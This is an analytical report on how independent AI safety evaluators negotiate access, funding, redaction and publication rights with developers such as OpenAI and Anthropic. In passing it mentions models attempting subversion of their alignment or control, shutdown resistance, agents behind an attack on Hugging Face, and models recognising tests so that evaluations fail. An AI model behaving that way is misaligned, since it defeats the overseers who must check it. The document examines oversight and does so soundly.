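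Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI, the lead institute behind the proposal, in January 2026. According to The Decoder, it had raised $7.5 million by its launch, including donations from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage presented these donors as insiders who want more accountability, and he may well be right, but METR's rule would still require METR to refuse the same gifts. Both organisations want independent auditing, but they disagree about whether an evaluator may accept such money, and Brundage and colleagues' call for disclosure does not settle which is right.

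Kalkar and colleagues write about independent verification organisations, licensed outside bodies that would check whether an AI system meets set criteria. They want neutrality to be an explicit requirement for both the organisation and each evaluator, so that neither starts with a preferred finding. Financial relationships, institutional incentives and ideological commitments should not determine which evidence an evaluator considers, how they interpret the results or what they report. This requirement is broader than a ban on company money, because it would apply equally to an evaluator whose donors hope for alarming results.

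They also argue that separating teams or hiring people with good credentials is not enough. They compare evaluators with forensic scientists, who had to develop safeguards because expertise and good intentions do not prevent bias. Under their scheme, an outside body would decide who qualifies as a verification organisation and would receive every full report, including the confidential parts. If a developer disputed a finding on technical grounds, other verification organisations with no role in the original evaluation would review it, paid from a reserve in a common fund. Any unresolved issue would stay visible in the record. An auditor would find these rules easier to apply than the general demand for neutrality, because it is possible to check for a missing plan or an unrecorded dispute but not to observe which finding someone prefers.

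### What the law asks of auditors

Kalkar and colleagues also summarise the American laws, most of which date from 2026. California passed two in September. SB 813 lets an organisation apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for designation as an independent verification organisation by showing "expertise, independence, and documented methods". Organisations that want to do this work must be designated by 2028, but developers do not have to hire one. AB 1405 creates a public register that AI auditors must join by 2029. The register will help anyone trying to trace an auditor's clients and owners, but registration alone is not evidence of independence.

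Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July. From 1 January 2028, the law requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. Kalkar and colleagues add that the audits are annual and that auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" from frontier companies. On a strict reading, financial independence is hard to reconcile with developers commissioning the audits, because an auditor paid by a developer has a financial tie to it. A more workable reading would allow the fee but forbid shares, loans and heavy reliance on one client. Apollo might then have to add a limit on income from any single developer.

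Connecticut's HB 5222 sets up a pilot with up to five verification organisations. A company that passes verification can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit. That gives the company a new reason to prefer a lenient verifier, so the state will have to examine more closely who pays the verifiers. Ohio has proposed a voluntary licence that requires independence from the AI industry, and the state could revoke it if the holder's independence were compromised. The power to revoke would be valuable because most ties change after an evaluator applies. A discussion draft in Congress would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This immunity could protect an honest evaluator from an angry developer, but it would also remove one way of exposing a careless or captured evaluator, since lawsuits can force organisations to hand over internal documents.

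In the European Union, developers can use outside evaluations to help show that they comply with the AI Act, under a code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The AI Office was still working out what would make those evaluators independent when the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop planned for 15 July. The requirements under discussion concern evaluators that developers engage, and the workshop excluded the experts whom the Commission itself may appoint to evaluate models. METR works under contract for the office that is drafting rules for organisations like it, which puts it in an awkward position.

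As Kalkar and colleagues and the Commission describe them, none of these measures mentions an evaluator's own donors. Illinois comes closest, but its condition concerns independence from frontier companies, so an evaluator that took no fees and received 40% of its budget from a philanthropist who holds Anthropic shares could probably meet it. California's agency has more room to act, since it must decide what "independence" means before it designates anyone. It could ask each applicant what share of its income comes from donors with large stakes in AI developers, and ask again every year.

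## Securing the right to publish in agreements with AI companies

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still need its permission to publish. Before seeing an unreleased model, the evaluator has to sign an agreement to keep certain things secret, which is binding whether or not the developer pays it. If the evaluator publishes too much, the developer can sue for breach of contract or refuse it access to the next model.

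The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on structuring and negotiating the agreements for its Frontier Risk Report, which METR published in May 2026. Legal advice is a sensible expense for an evaluator because a single definition in a contract can determine which results it may publish.

### OpenAI's published contract terms

One of the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 lets an assessor use its own results for research and academic publication if the use is not commercial, it does not disclose OpenAI's confidential information, and OpenAI approves the publication in writing beforehand. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The excerpt sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer and does not limit its reasons for refusing, so OpenAI could block a paper by not replying.

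The same excerpt defines confidential information to include the outputs of any model version that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. If an evaluator tests a version in March and OpenAI instead releases a slightly different one in April, the March results remain confidential. A separate excerpt makes this explicit by exempting only results from versions that OpenAI has made generally available. The evaluator could repeat its tests on the April version, but it could not report a dangerous behaviour that OpenAI had removed before the release.

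That separate excerpt also ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets. By then the developer will usually have replaced the model several times. OpenAI says it tries to enable publication. METR and Apollo Research have both published work after its review, but that work doesn't show what else they might have published under different terms.

### Four agreements from 2026

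Evaluators negotiated quite different terms over the following year. The table compares METR's Frontier Risk Report with three engagements at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms on which METR and a Redwood Research employee investigated the attack on Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* covers a pilot in which METR and Redwood examined how OpenAI monitors its agents. The last column covers the pilot that Apollo Research announced on 16 November in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

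| Clause | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face investigation | Summer monitoring pilot | Apollo's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks from AI agents inside four developers, February to March | Seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July | OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on 21 July | Four claims, for agreed models and periods |
| What the developer may remove | Its own non-public information | Any non-public information except the high-level scope and terms | Sensitive information | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
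| Can the evaluator tell readers about redactions? | Yes, but METR noted only those it judged highly relevant | Yes, in wording agreed with OpenAI, plus a summary statement | Not independently | Yes, and it can explain their effect |
| What the public receives | A full report | A full report | A broad summary | Two reports |
| Payment from the developer | None; free tokens | None; about $400,000 of free credits | None to METR under its policy; Redwood's terms unconfirmed | Probably, at market rates |

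The Hugging Face investigation and the monitoring pilot overlapped in time and involved the same company and the same two evaluation organisations, but the evaluators secured a way to tell readers about redactions in only one of them. An evaluator's reputation is therefore a poor guide to its rights in a particular engagement.

### Scope and access

A developer that controls the scope may never need to redact anything, because the evaluator will not see the awkward material. OpenAI set the dates for the Hugging Face investigation, which did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or how OpenAI investigated the attack and planned to fix the problems. OpenAI had agreed at the outset that Wijk and colleagues could list such exclusions, and they did. Without that right, an evaluator may have to publish a narrow assessment that readers could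 mistake for a broad one.

Apollo's scope has already caused a public dispute. Apollo is to examine four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or control. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning about it would be detectable.

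In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI planned to give initially. Chen said that evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more (Infobae, 2026, *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría*). Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

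They may be describing the same arrangement. OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, divided Apollo's work into two stages and described the access Apollo would have in the first. A single training run could provide good evidence on the first claim but very little on what models do during internal use. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, therefore expects that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. The agreement could have prevented much of this argument by naming the models, training runs and records needed for each claim and setting a start date for the second stage.

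Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency". This right presumably allowed Meinke to complain publicly within three weeks of the pilot's announcement. Chen said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still under way, so Apollo may lose some goodwill by using the right, even though OpenAI had agreed to it.

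A company can also limit access within an agreed scope. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI promised not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names.

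Apollo must do the work on OpenAI's equipment, as the evaluators did in the summer monitoring pilot, where the devices never left the building. This protects OpenAI's secrets, but an evaluator may be unable to consult its own notes if someone later disputes its report. An evaluator could ask the developer to preserve the evidence for, say, two years and allow access to it during a dispute.

### Redactions, and whether readers learn of them

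A redaction right does less damage if the grounds are narrow and readers can see where the developer has used it. The grounds in the Hugging Face agreement were broad, since OpenAI could remove almost anything that was not public, but the redactions were fairly visible. The evaluators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and the evaluators paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets so that readers could tell them from quotations.

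At the front of the report, Wijk and colleagues stated that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. If OpenAI removed something important and the two sides could not agree on how to describe it, the evaluators would have to qualify that statement, and readers would then know that something important was missing, though not what it was.

METR used a similar statement in its Frontier Risk Report, but relied heavily on its own judgement of which redactions mattered. It acknowledged that companies had removed several interesting details supporting its main claims without any note in the text. It would be more informative to report how many passages each company removed and their general subject. A note such as "seven passages removed, five about model design and two about monitoring" would seldom reveal confidential information.

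In the monitoring pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public received a broad summary. A reader of the summary cannot tell whether the evaluators left out a detail because it was minor or OpenAI removed it. According to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

Apollo's terms are the best of the four. They let Apollo explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. But OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, which would leave readers relying on Apollo's word. The ban on removing findings just because they are unfavourable may also be hard to enforce. Most damaging facts about an unreleased model are also confidential, so a company can usually cite confidentiality. One solution would be to let a government institute read the removed passages in confidence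 and say publicly whether the stated reason was genuine.

Evaluators sometimes remove information on their own initiative. Apollo Research redacts sensitive material from its publications and gives each new project its highest level of secrecy by default. Evaluators should therefore state in a redaction notice who wanted the passage removed.

### Attestation

Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo may publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

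Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. If Apollo finds logs that prove this, it does not need an attestation, though OpenAI could still ask for redactions. If OpenAI controls the logs and withholds them, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the employee's account. OpenAI can confirm it, deny it or decline to answer.

This rule benefits both sides. An employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip, and a company has a fair interest in not having an offhand remark presented as its official position. The company also takes a risk if it formally attests to something false. But a refusal is informative only if readers know roughly what the company refused to confirm. Readers would learn a great deal from "OpenAI declined to attest to how long a monitor was inactive" but almost nothing from "OpenAI declined one attestation." Before signing an agreement, an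 evaluator should settle how specifically it may describe a refusal.

### Review periods and informal influence

METR gave the four developers a week to comment on its Frontier Risk Report, but no right to approve it. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. The developers had already decided what non-public information METR could use, so the week was only for corrections and additions.

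If an agreement sets no deadline for the developer's review, the developer can delay a report until it no longer matters. The monitoring pilot ended on 11 August, and the evaluators announced its results 72 days later, on 22 October. They may have spent some of that time writing. The Hugging Face evaluators published their report ten days after their last visit to OpenAI. A sound clause would give the developer a fixed number of working days to identify each passage it wants removed and give a reason for each, and would let the evaluator publish if the developer does not reply in that time.

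Reviews also give developers informal influence. OpenAI's comments on the Hugging Face report went beyond redactions, and Wijk and colleagues changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. These changes may well have improved it. But the evaluators also disclosed that they were conscious that the investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to examine serious incidents in future, and that this affected their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction.

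This was similar to METR's admission about its Frontier Risk Report in May, and METR took no payment for either report. A contract cannot remove this kind of pressure, but an evaluator can reduce it by having someone who does not deal with the developer decide whether to accept changes in tone.

### The silent exit

Each company taking part in METR's Frontier Risk Report could leave, for any reason, at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. METR would then have published nothing to show that the company had taken part. A company could read METR's private report about it and leave if it disliked the findings. METR gave this arrangement as an example of how its relationships with companies had shaped the exercise.

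Suppose five companies join an assessment and METR finds serious problems at one of them. If that company withdraws, the public report covers only the other four, which have no serious problems. Every sentence in the report may be true, but readers will have too favourable a view of the industry. They cannot correct for this because they do not know a fifth company took part.

An evaluator that promises to keep withdrawals confidential also has a harder time reassuring readers when no company has withdrawn. If it wrote "no company withdrew" whenever this was true, omitting the sentence from a later report would reveal a withdrawal. To keep its promise, it has to leave the sentence out of every report.

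METR's reason for the offer is understandable. The exercise had no established template, and companies might have refused to join if leaving would bring bad publicity. METR said the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability" and called for clearer disclosure standards in future. Letting companies leave silently was defensible to get a first round started, but it would be much harder to defend in a regular assessment that the public relied on.

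An evaluator can prevent participants from withdrawing unnoticed by naming them before work begins. OpenAI did this in November when it announced its four assessors. Apollo has promised two reports, so people would notice if it now published nothing. Announcing early works even if the contract doesn't mention withdrawal, and it works equally well if the evaluator leaves.

### METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI

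The other three November engagements have different terms. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

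Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. According to Mowshowitz, it is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because the models a developer withholds may be the most worrying. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to its earlier report that OpenAI would not release its next Astra model because of safety worries. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed a problem in such a model, it could tell OpenAI but not the public. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, with access to more models.

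Goodfire's researchers will use its platform to study models during training. OpenAI described its own researchers as the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is right, Goodfire should disclose this alongside any findings about OpenAI, because OpenAI might try to buy it again.

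It is only partly clear which assessors OpenAI is paying. METR does not accept compensation for risk assessments, so OpenAI is presumably giving it only access and tokens. OpenAI is very probably paying Apollo. This is an inference from their general policies, since Apollo normally asks for fair market pay and OpenAI offers payment to all its assessors, but Infobae also describes Apollo as contracted by OpenAI. Goodfire sells its technology and may be charging too. Transluce will receive tools and computing power from OpenAI, but a fee is unconfirmed. Each organisation could clear this up by stating in its report whether OpenAI paid it.

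### Whether the terms amount to employee-level access

In September, Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Apollo Research and METR have both argued for such access. Apollo wrote in September that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which began much earlier in development. In October, METR wrote that outside researchers should ideally have access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have".

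The difference can determine what an evaluator can conclude. A model might pass a shutdown-resistance test because it has learned to obey, or because its developer trained it on that kind of test. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety organisation, argued that evaluators need access to training data and logs to tell which explanation is correct.

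By this standard, the November agreements fall short. The engagements are temporary, the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may speak to. Transluce said that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements as a start but points out that none of them provides for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator.

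Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the evaluation teams. It argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what evaluators may examine. Mother Jones discloses its own conflict of interest, as its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made the more serious accusation that this structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why the auditors had to do this after Altman's public promise. The three may have a grievance against OpenAI, but they worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation and know how its evaluators operated.

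There is no public evidence that OpenAI has used the November terms to hide a finding, but a company could. For example, a problem might appear in a training run outside the agreed scope, and the only employees who knew about it might not be on the list of people the evaluators could question. Apollo's rights to report redactions and refusals would not help, because the evaluators would never hear of the problem and the company would have nothing to redact and no attestation to refuse.

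OpenAI says it designed its procedures, with the assessors' input, to balance deep access with security, confidentiality, oversight and independence. It notes that the field has no standard terms for embedded assessments. Developers have reason to be cautious, since evaluators often work with several competitors. The Straits Times reports that companies fear evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals.

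These concerns are good reasons to vet evaluators, require company devices and limit copying. They are a weaker reason to let OpenAI choose which employees evaluators may question, because evaluators would owe the same duty of secrecy whoever gave them the information. But OpenAI could also use vetting to block critical researchers. The agreement could require OpenAI to give a written security reason for each rejection, and let the evaluator publish the number of rejections.

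OpenAI presented the assessments as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord. The accord does not define independence, so the November agreements may well satisfy it while falling short of Altman's promise.

### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI by giving six METR researchers employee-level access. Earlier, for an October 2025 review, METR read an unredacted Anthropic risk report and praised the company for being more transparent about what it had redacted from the public version. But for the Frontier Risk Report a few months later, Anthropic had the same rights to redact material and exit silently as the other three developers.

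Apollo Research has also disclosed an assessment that it did not complete. Its list of assessments, *Scheming research*, includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with a note that Apollo declined to provide a formal assessment.

Employee-level access does not in itself give METR a right to publish, because employees usually need their employer's permission to write about the confidential material they can read. METR's position at Anthropic therefore also depends on what Anthropic may redact, how long it may take to review a report, and whether METR can tell readers about redactions or an early end to the arrangement.

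## Committing in advance to withdraw or speak out

Even under a well-negotiated agreement, a developer can pressure an evaluator by providing less access than it promised, asking for a gentler conclusion or hinting that the next contract depends on the report. An evaluator that waits until then to decide how to respond will have to do so while its income and access are at risk. If it publishes a commitment beforehand to withdraw or speak out, the developer has a reason not to apply pressure, and outsiders can check whether the evaluator does what it promised.

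### Four promises

An evaluator that promises to "walk away" may be promising to decline bad terms, to stop work, to say publicly that work has stopped, or to say why. It can keep one of these promises without making the others. If it stops work and says nothing, it avoids putting its name to a bad assessment, but readers don't learn that anything went wrong. The table shows how each promise could work.

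| Promise | Trigger | Who decides | What a confidentiality agreement can still forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline bad terms | A draft contract contains a clause that the evaluator has publicly ruled out | Whoever signs contracts; only the board can make an exception | Naming the developer or repeating its proposed terms, if the evaluator agreed to keep the negotiations secret |
| Stop work | The developer presses for a changed finding, or withdraws access that the work needs | Someone who neither manages the client nor raises money | Using what the evaluator has already learned |
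| Say that work stopped | Any engagement ends early, whoever ended it | Nobody; the notice goes out automatically | Revealing that the engagement existed |
| Say why | Pressure or a broken agreement caused the early end | The board, after hearing both sides | Revealing any non-public fact behind the reason, including the disputed finding |

A promise to decline funding is the easiest to keep, because the evaluator has not yet come to rely on the money. It works best when the trigger is a specific clause, such as one giving the developer the right to approve conclusions. A vague trigger, such as "terms that threaten our independence", lets the people who want the contract decide whether it applies.

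The trigger for stopping work needs to be more carefully defined, because developers and evaluators argue about wording in almost every review. One workable rule is that the evaluator stops if the developer asks it to change a conclusion without offering new evidence, and repeats the request after the evaluator has refused in writing. A confidentiality agreement will rarely require an evaluator to keep working, but the contract for the work might require it to repay its fee if it stops.

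An evaluator should promise to announce any engagement that ends early, whatever the reason. If it announced only the departures caused by pressure, every announcement would be an accusation, and the developer's lawyers would treat it as one. Notices are routine if they also follow staff shortages and changed plans. But a secrecy clause like the one in Epoch's FrontierMath contract, or a silent exit like the one METR offered four developers, would prevent the evaluator from giving notice. The evaluator therefore has to secure an exception before it signs, such as a sentence allowing either side to state the engagement's subject and dates and whether it ended early.

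The hardest part of withdrawing publicly is giving the reason, because the reason is often confidential too. In a note on its June evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said that OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the text only for confidentiality and intellectual property, and METR said it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone because of the review. If that understanding had broken down, METR could have withdrawn but might not have been free to explain what it had found. An evaluator can prepare for this by agreeing in advance on a short list of publishable reasons that reveal no facts about the model, such as "insufficient access" or "disagreement about findings".

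### What evaluators have promised in public

FAR.AI's transparency page, Apollo Research's published conditions and IAPS's governance rules contain no promise to withdraw publicly under pressure. No title or summary in METR's list of posts, which runs to November 2026, announces one. Another evaluator may have made such a promise, or one of these four may have made it in an unpublished board resolution or staff agreement.

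FAR.AI comes closest to such a commitment. In *We are committed to transparency*, it says its staff "have turned down contracts that restrict our rights" to publish. Past refusals are better evidence than a stated intention. But FAR.AI does not say how many contracts it refused, when, or how much they were worth, and turning down a $20,000 contract would show much less resolve than turning down a $2 million one. It could publish the number and approximate value of its refusals each year without naming the companies.

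In its other statement, FAR.AI promises that it will "never enter into an agreement" that would "jeopardize" its freedom to comment on "publicly available models". The word "never" allows no exceptions, and "jeopardize" should rule out any clause that creates even a risk of silence. But the promise doesn't cover unreleased models, and FAR.AI's tests of those often stay confidential.

FAR.AI probably gives up little by making this promise about OpenAI's models, because it is keeping a freedom that OpenAI already allows. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI wrote that evaluators who test a released model independently may publish without its approval. Results from testing before release stay under a confidentiality agreement or need approval. The promise would matter more with a developer that tried to make evaluators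 stay silent about its public models in exchange for access to its private ones.

Neither statement commits FAR.AI to stop an engagement that goes wrong, or to tell anyone that it has stopped. Apollo's refusal to do work that would misrepresent its results is closer to a promise to stop, since a developer's demands might become misleading only after work has begun. But Apollo has not committed to announcing such a refusal.

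### Apollo and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research has publicly declined to assess a model at least once. Its *A Science of Scheming* lists 16 entries for assessments of developers' models since August 2024, nearly all with a sentence or two on what the models did. The entry for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, dated 5 February 2026, reads: "We declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6." Apollo gives no reason there.

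This appears to have happened for technical reasons, not as a protest. According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a forum post about Anthropic's report on the model, Apollo could not get meaningful results because the model's evaluation awareness, its tendency to recognise that it is being tested, was too high. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, its good behaviour is little evidence of how it would behave otherwise. The post is a secondhand account, but its explanation is plausible because Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the subjects of its own alignment assessment of Opus 4.6. Neither source shows any sign that Anthropic put pressure on Apollo.

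High evaluation awareness has not always led Apollo to decline. In May it published its finding that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate it had observed. Apollo may have had more time with Muse Spark or used different tests, but a reader can't tell from the two entries.

The episode shows why an evaluator should give a reason even when the reason is mundane. One more sentence would have told readers whether Apollo had doubts about its tests, about the model or about Anthropic. The entry is still useful, because if Apollo had left Opus 4.6 off its list, readers might have assumed that Anthropic had not asked.

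### How auditors' departures become public

When the auditor of a US listed company resigns, declines reappointment or is dismissed, the company must report this within four business days, even if nobody promised in advance to announce it. The company reports it under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, the form used to notify investors of important events, and must state which of the three happened and when. It must also describe any disagreement with the auditor over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit during roughly the previous two years, if the auditor would have mentioned the disagreement in its report had it not been settled. The company must also disclose certain warnings from the auditor, such as advice that the auditor could no longer rely on what managers told it.

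The company then has to show this account to the former auditor, ask for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with it, and file the letter publicly. An executive who invents a harmless explanation therefore risks being publicly contradicted. But the rule does not require a general explanation, so if an auditor leaves because it distrusts the managers and has never told them so, investors may learn little more than the date it left. Britain's Companies Act 2006 goes further by requiring a listed company's departing auditor to state its reasons in writing. The statement normally goes to the shareholders and the public register unless a court intervenes.

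AI evaluators have no equivalent duty, and most of their clients are not required to be evaluated. Every listed company must have an auditor, so investors notice when one is missing, but people can notice a missing AI evaluator only if the developer or the evaluator announced the engagement at the start.

Compulsory assessment would make an assessor's departure easier to spot. Kalkar and colleagues describe the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, under which licensed organisations would assess large frontier developers every six months. The regulator of such a scheme could copy Item 4.01 by requiring developers to report any change of assessor and letting the old assessor file a reply. Until then, evaluators can write a similar rule into their contracts, requiring a joint notice within four business days and allowing each side to attach a short comment.

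### Signalling by removing a statement

An evaluator that cannot get such a clause might try to communicate through silence. Internet companies have done this with a warrant canary, a regularly published statement that the company has received no secret government order. The company drops the statement if an order arrives. Reddit included such a statement in its transparency report for 2014 and left it out of the next one, and readers inferred that it had received an order.

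An evaluator could post a dated statement each month that no developer has asked it to change a conclusion for any reason except accuracy, confidentiality or security. If a developer made such a request in March, the evaluator would not post the April statement. Donors and journalists would then know to ask questions, even though the evaluator had not directly disclosed the request.

A missing statement is a weak signal, though, because a lawyer may have advised removing it or somebody may have dropped it when redesigning the website. If the evaluator works with four developers, readers cannot tell which one applied the pressure, and the three that behaved well come under suspicion too. The evaluator also has to restore the statement before using it to warn of a second incident, and readers might take that to mean the first problem is over.

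Withdrawing a standing statement may also be legally risky, because some confidentiality clauses cover indirect disclosure and a court could decide that deliberately removing a sentence amounts to revealing the fact. METR trains its staff to avoid this kind of inference, teaching them that even a denial can give information away. Evaluators that use a standing statement should therefore show it to each developer before signing and get written agreement that they may withdraw it. A developer willing to agree to that might also agree to a plain notice, which would be clearer.

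The evaluator alone decides whether a request counts as pressure. Leaving up a statement that it has not been pressured is easier than withdrawing it, and nobody outside can tell when the statement has become false. It would help to give the decision to a named board member who has no part in fundraising. It would also help to let an outside auditor compare the statement with the evaluator's correspondence.

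### Whether an evaluator can afford to leave

Developers will take a promise to withdraw seriously only if the evaluator could survive keeping it. Suppose an evaluator spends $6 million a year, has just enough income to cover this, and holds $1 million in reserve.

If one developer's contract brings in $3 million a year, leaving it opens a gap of $250,000 a month and the reserve lasts four months. If the contract brings in $0.6 million, the gap is $50,000 a month and the reserve lasts 20 months. With R as the reserve and L as the annual income lost, the time available is

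12 × R ÷ L months

Four months is very little time to replace half an organisation's income. Twenty months gives it time to apply for grants and try other funders if some turn it down. The $0.6 million contract is the most developer revenue that FAR.AI's 10% cap would allow an organisation with total revenue of $6 million. A cap like this therefore makes a threat to leave more credible than a strongly worded promise would.

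The evaluator with the $3 million contract could instead save more. To last 20 months without the contract, it would need $5 million, or ten months of its total spending, which is a lot for a small charity to accumulate. It could also dismiss enough staff to save $1.5 million a year. That would halve the funding gap and make the original reserve last eight months, but researchers who knew they would lose their jobs might argue against leaving. A notice period in the contract helps less when the evaluator leaves than when the developer does, because the developer may owe nothing to an evaluator that leaves.

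The reserve also has to be money the evaluator may spend on anything. At the end of 2024, FAR.AI held $14.8 million that donors had restricted to particular purposes, so it could not freely use that money to replace lost consulting fees. METR's net assets at the end of 2024 equalled about eight months of that year's spending, and it has no developer contract to lose. But it needs developers' models and internal records, which no reserve can replace.

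Individuals face a similar calculation. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported in 2024 that Daniel Kokotajlo, now one of Apollo's directors, said he had given up equity in OpenAI so that he could criticise the company in future. Giving up the equity first makes his willingness to speak easier to believe. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, Sam Altman later said that in May of that year OpenAI had removed clauses that required employees to stay silent and allowed the company to take back stock options it had already granted. An evaluator that hires from developers should ask whether any old exit agreement still restricts what a new employee may say, since its promise to speak out is worth less if its lead researcher can't speak too.

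### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also depend on developers' employees, who may have more to lose than the evaluators do. On 8 October 2026, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang announced that OpenAI had dismissed them the previous week. All three worked on safety, and two had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigators. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

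Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. In an open letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three researchers wrote that he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

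Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it. She did not say that OpenAI had cited contact with evaluators in her case, but she warned colleagues that anyone who works closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had said in their letter, and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. It also said each of them had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

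Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. OpenAI's denial that it punished people for raising concerns could be true even if it disciplined them for what they told an evaluator. The statement that the mishandling went "beyond" the evaluation work suggests that some of it happened during that work.

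Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. So far it has not. In November, OpenAI named METR as one of its four assessors, though with a narrower scope than METR had proposed.

The dismissals can still discourage employees from helping evaluators, whatever the three researchers did. An employee who hears that the official contact lost his job over his communication with METR, but not what he did wrong, has good reason to share less than the rules allow. The researchers, who are not neutral witnesses, reported that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Even so, it would be surprising if nobody had become more cautious.

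The November agreements add to the risk. If an employee not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. But an employee who wants to report a problem that managers have ignored would first be identified to the company. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, argued that such employees are valuable because "they tell you what you're missing".

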